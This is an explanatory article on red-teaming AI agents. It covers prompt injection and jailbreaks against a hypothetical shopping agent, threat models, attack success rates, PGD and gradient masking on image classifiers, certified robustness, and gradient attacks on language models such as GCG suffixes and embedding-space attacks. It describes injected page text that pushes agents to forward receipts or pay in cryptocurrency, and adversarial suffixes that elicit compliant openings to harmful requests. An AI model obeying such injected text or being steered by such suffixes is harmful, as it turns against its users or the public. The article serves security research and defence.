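# Red-teaming AI agents with gradient attacks and jailbreak prompts

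## What is tested when an AI agent is red-teamed?

Red-teaming an AI agent means attacking it under stated rules to learn how it fails. The testers, who may work for the company that built the agent, a government institute or a university, imitate real attackers. Two families of attack dominate the research. Gradient attacks compute a harmful input from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input step by step in the direction that most helps the attacker. Jailbreak prompts are texts, usually in ordinary language, that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People write them by hand or search for them using other models. Both families produce adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make a model behave in ways its developer or user does not want.

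### The agent loop

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts an AI model, processes each output, for instance by calling a function that the output selects, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Suppose a person asks a shopping agent with a browser and an email account to buy a kettle for under 40 dollars and email the receipt to a flatmate. The agent repeats four steps until it finishes the task or reaches some limit.

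An AI agent repeats four steps: observe, generate, parse and act. First, the program gathers the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a screenshot or the text of the current web page, and the results of earlier steps. The model reads this material and writes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software then searches the continuation for a command in a fixed format, such as a click at certain coordinates or a call to the email function with a recipient, a subject and a body. The software carries out the command, and whatever happens next on the screen goes into the next observation.

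All the text in an observation reaches the model as one long sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only special markers in the sequence distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's request or the contents of a web page; nothing in the model's architecture separates them. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database executes data typed into a form as if it were a command. The parsing step makes the attacker's work harder. To send the attacker's email, for example, the model must output a well-formed call with the right recipient; writing "I will send the email" is not enough.

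An agent's command runs once it passes the parser, so a mistake can spend money before anyone reviews it. A chatbot's bad answer is only text until somebody acts on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes every tool call as a real-world side effect that may be irreversible, and adds that small deviations in a plan can compound over many steps. Even an unsophisticated attack can cause harmful actions. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models went shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, with only Claude Opus never buying it.

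### Three attackers

Three people might attack the shopping agent. Its own user might type a jailbreak prompt to get past the model's refusal to send a shop a false injury claim. Someone who writes a page that the agent will visit might hide an instruction in it, such as an order to forward the user's receipts to an outside address. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A seller might upload a product photo with small, calculated changes to its pixels so that the agent orders the seller's 90-dollar kettle despite the 40-dollar limit.

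The page author's attack is a prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak by whose intent the attack defies. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, and the harm usually falls on the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, who may lose private data, files or money. Chu makes the same point by ranking how much weight an agent should give each source, with its developer first, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and finally whatever it finds in its environment. According to Chu, most agents implicitly treat material from the environment as highly trustworthy, and the page author exploits that trust.

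The literature uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user is the attacker, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. The techniques overlap too, since a page author who wants something the model would normally refuse also has to overcome the refusal. The clearest way to separate the terms is by who wrote the text. A jailbreak prompt is text from the user that defeats the developer's restrictions, and a prompt injection is a set of instructions from a third party that turns the agent against its user. The seller, like the page author, is outside the conversation, but the altered photo need not contain any readable instruction.

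### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model lists a test's assumptions about the attacker: who they are, which input they control, what access they have to the model, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. A threat model for the shopping agent might look like this:

| | User | Page author | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | the request | text on one page | one product photo |
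| Access to the model | text replies only | text replies only, from a private account with the same agent | weights of a similar open model; text replies from the real one |
| Limit | tries before the provider closes the account | space on the page | size of the change to each pixel |
| Succeeds if | the agent sends the false claim | the agent forwards the receipt | the agent orders the 90-dollar kettle |

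Published threat models differ in how much of the agent's input the attacker controls. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) assumes an ordinary user of a shopping, classifieds or social media site who controls only their own content. The attacker may add one piece of text to a listing or alter one image within a perturbation budget of ε = 16/256, which means that no colour value in the image may change by more than a sixteenth of its full range. About 95% of the pixels in the agent's screenshot remain unchanged. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, mainly assumes an attacker who controls both what the user types and what the agent reads from outside, but not the system prompt or the model. This attacker is stronger than a user or page author alone, and an attack that succeeds in this setting might require control of both inputs.

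Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. White-box attackers have the weights, so they can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would change the output. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and observe outputs. Some of them also see the model's probabilities for each possible next token, so they can tell that a change has helped even when the visible answer is still a refusal. The others see only the text.

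A merchant without the shop agent's weights can still use gradients by building the attack on an open model and hoping it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) assumes such a merchant, who fully controls one product image but cannot change competitors' images or the site's code. It also assumes the merchant has the test screenshot or equivalent knowledge of the page layout, which the paper concedes is more than a real merchant uploading a photo would have.

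Attackers differ in how much they know about the situation, apart from what they know about the model. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task and the state of the user's files from one who knows only the general kind of task. Someone who plants text in a web page normally knows only the general kind, since the next visitor may want a kettle or a toaster and the text has to work for both. Hofer and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the agent's design, including its tools and prompt format. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

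An attack budget can limit the number of tries, the number of queries and the computing time, as well as the changes to pixels. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow a lot of computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much harder it makes an attack. They don't consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A shop could reasonably choose a smaller budget if it wanted to estimate next year's fraud losses rather than find out whether the defence can be broken.

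The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. For agents, the judge can often be a short program that inspects the state of the world afterwards. AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, checks after each run whether, for example, the email was sent or the money moved. A program could likewise check whether an order for the 90-dollar kettle exists. The user's jailbreak is harder to judge, because a program can confirm that the agent sent a message to the shop, but a person or model has to read the message to decide whether it amounts to fraud.

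With a judge in place, testers can compute an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. If J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over n goals

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

An attacker who achieves 12 of 100 goals has an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%. Reports should give the number of attempts per goal alongside the ASR, because an attacker with fifty attempts at each goal will usually achieve more goals than an attacker with one.

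### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

The older use of red-teaming is to find examples of failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It identifies the freedom to adapt the test to the system as the method's main advantage over a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this use to an "existence proof". One run in which the shopping agent forwards a receipt to a stranger proves that this can happen, and the developer can start fixing it the same day.

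Testers who are looking for examples should be free to drop dull ideas, follow hunches and change their goal halfway through, but their success rate is then a poor measure of how easily the agent can be attacked. Suppose a team makes 300 failed attempts, then finds a wording that works and repeats it successfully 60 times to study it. Sixty successes in 360 attempts is 17%, but that number mostly reflects how many times the team chose to repeat the wording that worked.

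Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify three things before measuring an attack success rate (ASR): a precise criterion of success, a distribution of attack goals from which the test goals are sampled, and the conditions of the attack, such as access, resources and information. Only then does the ASR estimate the probability that an attack of this kind succeeds against this system. They also distinguish the success criterion from the judge's imperfect application of it. Because the design is fixed in advance, testers cannot change course to pursue unexpected findings.

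It therefore matters which of the two uses a team has in mind before it starts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions for planners, including which threat model the exercise probes and whether it is meant to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities or identify a broad range. One use can also follow the other. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. For example, an injection that a tester finds by luck can become one of several hundred fixed test cases within days. In either use, failing to break an agent does not show that it is safe, and the limits of an exercise's scope need a separate account.

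### Why image classifiers were easier

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, gave researchers an unusually well-defined problem. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker has to find an altered image x′ that the classifier labels as something other than y, without changing any pixel value by more than ε, often 8/255. Anyone can check both conditions. The limit on pixel changes excludes cases like replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, which changes the label but isn't an attack. Resistance to such small changes is necessary for a classifier to be secure, though not sufficient, and researchers have still largely failed to achieve it after more than a decade of work.

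Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) argue that language models have made it hard to define both what counts as harmful output and what inputs an attacker may use. "Harmful" text has no formal definition. The input has no natural limit because some outputs should never appear whatever the user typed, so the attacker may use role-play, very long prompts or a conversation of many turns. Without a limit, trivial cases also count. For example, a user could paste in a dangerous passage and ask the model to repeat it, which would produce harmful text without revealing anything new.

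Some researchers argue that a language model faces a simpler demand than a classifier, a view Rando and colleagues also discuss. A classifier has to get the right answer in every context, while a language model only has to avoid producing certain things. But a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce and harder to test whether it complies.

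Success can be defined somewhat more precisely for attacks on agents than for chatbot jailbreaks, because a prompt injection often has a concrete goal, such as sending an email or making a payment. However, the text an attacker might use is still unlimited, and a fair test needs a realistic environment for the agent to work in. The attack using a seller's photo is closest to the original problem of adversarial examples for image classifiers, because the change to each pixel has a fixed limit and the order either goes through or does not.

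## How does projected gradient descent find an input that fools a model?

A seller who may change each pixel of a photo only slightly still has an enormous number of altered photos to choose from. PGD uses the model's weights to calculate whether to raise or lower the value of every pixel at once, so it doesn't have to try the photos one at a time. Nasr and colleagues note that algorithms needing little compute, such as PGD, broke the defences of image classifiers far more reliably than people could, although in 2025 they judged that people were better at attacking language models.

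### Loss, gradient and projection

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. During training, developers show the model images with known labels and adjust its weights to make the loss smaller. A PGD attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each pixel. Here, a pixel is a single number between 0 and 1, though a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the entry is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If the entry is negative, the attacker has to darken the pixel to raise the loss. Software computes the whole list by running the network once forwards and once backwards, however many pixels there are.

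Projection returns the image to the permitted set. When no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does this by clipping, which moves any pixel further than ε from its original value back to exactly ε away. The attacker also clips values below 0 or above 1, because an image file can't hold them.

PGD repeats one update:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, α is the step size, and Π is the projection. The update uses only the sign of each entry, not its size, because each pixel has its own limit, which doesn't depend on how much the other pixels change. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it can be described as minimising the negative of the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

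### A two-pixel example

Suppose a classifier labels images with only two pixels, a and b. It computes the score 3a − 2b − 0.5 and answers "kettle" if the score is above 0 and "toaster" if below. The original image, a kettle, has a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, so its score is 0.20. The attacker uses a perturbation limit of ε = 0.06, a step size of α = 0.04, and the standard loss for a two-way choice, log(1 + e^(−score)). This loss rises as the score falls, so each step darkens a and brightens b.

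| | a | b | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Step 2, before clipping | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Step 2, after clipping | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

After two steps, the model classifies the image as "toaster". More steps would not help the attacker, because clipping would bring the image back to (0.44, 0.46) every time.

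An attacker can change this score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.06 × (3 + 2) = 0.30, which is exactly the fall from 0.20 to −0.10. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that larger images allow larger changes in the score. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the maximum change is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no single value moves by more than ε. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can move by only 0.0006 with two values, but by almost 1 with the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n, which makes them about 55 times weaker than the calculated ones for an image of this size.

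Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it fails in practice. An image and its altered copy usually lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear classifier still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

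### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method, the attack that preceded PGD. It computes the gradient once and moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient. On the two-pixel classifier, it reaches (0.44, 0.46) in one step because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

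In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so a direction calculated at the original image may be wrong before the pixels have changed by ε. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared one-step and PGD attacks on a network they had trained to resist attack. The network recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and ε was 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD repeated from 20 starting points.

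PGD climbs the loss from its starting point, so it can stop at a low peak when a higher one exists elsewhere in the permitted set. The attacker therefore uses random restarts, running PGD from several random points within ε of the original and counting a success if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and found peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

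Step size also affects whether PGD succeeds. With ε = 0.06, five steps of 0.01 cannot reach the edge of the permitted set, while very large steps can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size as one reason PGD sometimes fails. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

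### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for defence as well. They described the aim of a robust classifier as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, and δ for any change within ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the developer solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

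Using a weak attack in the inner step leaves the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on examples from a one-step attack, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained this way learn to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces but have no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

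Their best-known results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. In 2017 their adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. In April 2026, the best for the same task was 73.71% on RobustBench, a leaderboard that retests published models with stronger attacks. An ordinary model was listed at 0.0%. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy listed was 42.66%.

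In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top CIFAR-10 model with 300 million additional synthetic images. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

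### Masked gradients

PGD can fail on a model that is easy to fool. Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. At (0.50, 0.40), a very small change to either pixel disappears in the rounding, so every entry of the gradient is 0. PGD stays where it is, and the tester records a failed attack. But the image (0.44, 0.46) rounds to (0.4, 0.5), which has a score of −0.30, so it still fools the classifier into calling the kettle a toaster. This is called gradient masking, where harmful inputs still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them.

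Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers claimed, without a formal proof, that they resisted white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, without exceeding the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. They traced the masking to three causes and developed a remedy for each:

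- Some defences use operations such as rounding, which have a zero or misleading gradient. The attacker runs the full defence going forwards but replaces the awkward operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the two-pixel case, this means ignoring the rounding on the way back. PGD then moves to (0.46, 0.44), which rounds to the original values, and next to (0.44, 0.46), where it succeeds.
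- Some defences alter each input at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences pass the input through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the chain.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in these tests.

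Gradients can also vanish by accident, in a model with no special defence. If the two-pixel classifier multiplied its score by 1,000, it would classify every image the same way. But the original image's score would become 200, and the gradient of the loss would be so small that 32-bit arithmetic would round it to 0. Croce and Hein found that this happens with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, when a model gives one class a probability close to 1. They proposed a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. One published model had an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the new loss.

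Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, each with a different loss. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging by the model's output scores. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

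### Checking whether the attack is broken

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a fault in the attack rather than strength in the model:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many steps | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
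| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | The attacker could turn every image into the same grey square |
| Random guessing finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses | A useful gradient should beat guesswork |
| A much larger ε brings no more success | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers for treating the list as conclusive, particularly when testing defences that add random noise inside the network. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few set-ups, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

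The more basic remedy is to design an attack for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 published defences they studied using only existing techniques, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried attacks meant to be adaptive. One defence masked gradients on purpose by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and saw the loss swing without steady progress. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training achieves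 alone.

Another of the 13 defences, which did not rely on masking, flagged an image as an attack if adding random noise changed the classifier's scores in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. PGD was easy to detect because it pushes the classifier towards extreme confidence in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to find an image whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence never detected it. No single method worked against all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

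Croce and Hein therefore recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it can overestimate a model's robustness. One model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first for CIFAR-10, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, which ranks it second. Researchers in neighbouring fields have also kept testing defences with fixed attacks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes this problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. These defences change the gradients that attackers need, and simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

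### Proving robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a failed attack may have missed an input that would fool the model. A better attack may lower that limit. Certified robustness provides a lower limit through certificates, which are mathematical proofs that the model's label for a particular image stays the same for every change within ε.

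The two-pixel classifier has a simple certificate. Its score can fall by at most 5ε, so with ε = 0.03 it cannot fall below 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. This proves, without testing any altered images, that no permitted change can make the classifier label this kettle a toaster. The proof cannot work with ε = 0.06, because PGD found a counterexample there.

For deep networks, one method replaces each pixel with its permitted range and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that could result. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can make the model misclassify the image. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method can fail to certify an image that no attack could change. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack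 of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The trade-off is low accuracy on unaltered images, at 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing works on larger images. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, for changes with a total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below 0.5. Within this limit, an attacker can change one value by nearly half its range, or every value in a 224 × 224 colour photo by only about a third of 1/255. The guarantee is also statistical. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing methods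 typically certify fewer than 0.1% of inputs wrongly and need thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network for each image.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish certificates from reported robust accuracy by what would refute them. A single altered image that changes the label within the certified limit refutes a certificate, but not a reported robust accuracy of 60%, which already allows for failures. Such an average can hide very weak spots, however. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of a network's training images, choosing ones already close to being misclassified, and then used adversarial training. PGD restored the original label for 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, whereas a conventional attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because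 PGD was pushing the mislabelled images back towards their true class.

A certificate covers only the kind and size of change named in the proof. Rotating a photo slightly or putting a sticker on the product can change many pixels by far more than ε. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which defeats certified defences with changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard for people to notice. A certificate for a new photo shows that the covered changes won't alter its label, but not that the label is correct. A proof about how a classifier labels a product photo also does not cover the text around the photo, or what an agent does after reading both.

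## How can a gradient attack work on text?

PGD works through small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. It can't change text this way because a language model reads text as a sequence of token numbers from a fixed vocabulary. If "kettle" is number 4,112, there is no token 4,112.04, and number 4,113 may stand for an unrelated word.

Trying every text is not feasible either, because an attacker filling 20 positions from a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁶ choices. Zou, Wang and colleagues noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that even the best earlier search methods often failed against models trained to refuse harmful requests.

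Gradients are still available inside the model. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers, and software can compute how the loss responds to small changes in those numbers. It can also compute a gradient for the choice of token itself by representing that choice as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

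### Aiming for a compliant opening

A harmful answer can take countless forms, so the attacker has to decide what the loss should measure. Zou and colleagues chose the start of the reply. Their attack leaves the user's request as it is and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens placed after it. The suffix should make the model likely to begin by agreeing and restating the request, for example with "Sure, here is a false injury claim". The loss is

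L = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | request, suffix)

where y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target opening. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If an opening has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.59 and the loss is 0.53. The attacker's limit is the length of the suffix, which need not make sense to a reader.

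Zou and colleagues expected that once a model began to agree, it would go on to answer. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer, because the model might more readily produce a different wording and the suffix would work for only one request. Targeting only the first word was also a problem, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" likely too.

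A compliant opening does not guarantee a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. The paper also reports that models sometimes refused in their first sentences and gave the harmful answer further down. A lower loss therefore doesn't always bring the attacker closer to a harmful answer, and a tester who relies on this loss may overestimate how robust a model is.

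### Greedy coordinate gradient

The attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. In their experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, and each step went as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix. This estimates, for each token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
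2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered texts and measure the loss.
5. Keep the text with the lowest loss.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and the gradient predicts that one token would lower it to 1.2 and another to 1.5. When the attacker runs the model, the first token might give 2.3 and the second 1.6. GCG would then keep the second, even though its predicted loss was higher. This testing makes GCG slow, since a 500-step attack runs the model 256,000 times to test swaps.

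An earlier method called AutoPrompt also shortlisted and tested tokens, but it considered swaps at only one position per step, while GCG considers swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two by trying to make open chat models produce exact harmful strings, with the same number of tests per step. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%.

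The test with exact strings also matters for agents, because a prompt injection can target a complete tool call. Getting the model to output that exact call comes much closer to causing harm than getting a compliant opening, but it is also harder.

GCG can also search for a universal suffix that works for many requests. The attacker sums the losses for several requests, adding each new request only after the suffix works for the earlier ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded for 98% of the new requests on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. They also found that such suffixes could transfer to closed models of the time.

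### Attacks that stay in embedding space

An attacker who controls the software that runs a model can skip the search for tokens and change the embeddings directly. Embeddings are continuous, like pixels, so ordinary gradient steps work and can change every position at once. The attacker adds a change δ to the embeddings and repeats

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(target | embeddings + δ))

which raises the probability of the target reply. The attacker can also limit the size of δ and project it back after each step, as PGD does for images.

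*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that embedding-space attacks triggered harmful behaviour in open models more efficiently than attacking tokens or training the model further. The attacks also extracted information that developers had supposedly removed from models.

The altered embeddings usually don't match any text. Someone who has downloaded an open model can feed them in, but someone writing a web page to mislead a shopping agent can only supply text. Rounding each embedding to the nearest token produces text, but that text may no longer have the same effect on the model. Embedding-space attacks therefore show what a person with the weights can extract from a model, but are weaker evidence of what an outsider can do to an agent.

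### PGD on mixtures of tokens

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapts PGD so that it ends with real text. During the attack, each position in the suffix holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "kettle" and 40% "toaster", and the model receives the same blend of their embeddings. The weights in a mixture must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is called the probability simplex, and its corners are the mixtures that contain a single token.

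Each round of the attack has four stages.

In the gradient step, the attacker changes all the weights at all positions in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights may be negative or may not add up to 1.

**Simplex projection** replaces the result with the nearest valid mixture. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the gradient step gives (0.7, 0.5, −0.1). The two positive weights add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from every weight to get (0.6, 0.4, −0.2). It then sets the negative weight to zero, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). A small positive weight can also become zero. For example, the answer would have been the same if the third weight had started at 0.05. To find the amount to subtract, the procedure sorts the weights and works out how many will stay above zero.

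**Entropy projection.** A mixture spread over many tokens may work well for the attacker but fail once a single token replaces it. Geisler and colleagues therefore use the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, to limit how evenly the weights can be spread. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the limit were 0.32, the projection would move this mixture directly away from the even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) until it reached (0.8, 0.2, 0). With more tokens, this move can produce negative weights, so the attacker must then repeat the simplex projection. One round may not reach the limit exactly, but repeated rounds eventually do.

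**Discretisation.** The attacker takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text and records the loss. The search then continues from the mixture rather than from this text. At the end, the attack returns the best real text found in any round.

The attack can also vary the length of the suffix. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model attends to it, so the attack can add or remove a token gradually. Both this feature and the entropy projection helped only a little. On Vicuna, the average loss was 0.092 without either, 0.085 with variable length and 0.078 with both, and these differences are small compared with the measurement error. Most of the improvement over GBDA, an earlier gradient method, came from how the attack represents mixtures. GBDA draws random, nearly one-hot samples from a set of adjustable weights,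 and nothing pushes those weights towards a single token.

Geisler and colleagues reported these results in 2024 for 100 harmful requests on Vicuna 1.3 7B:

| Attack | ASR after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD took about 1,700 steps per minute, while GCG took about 18. The times for PGD are averages from attacking 25 requests in parallel on one graphics processor. Geisler and colleagues also tuned PGD on this model with 50 of the requests, which may have improved its score.

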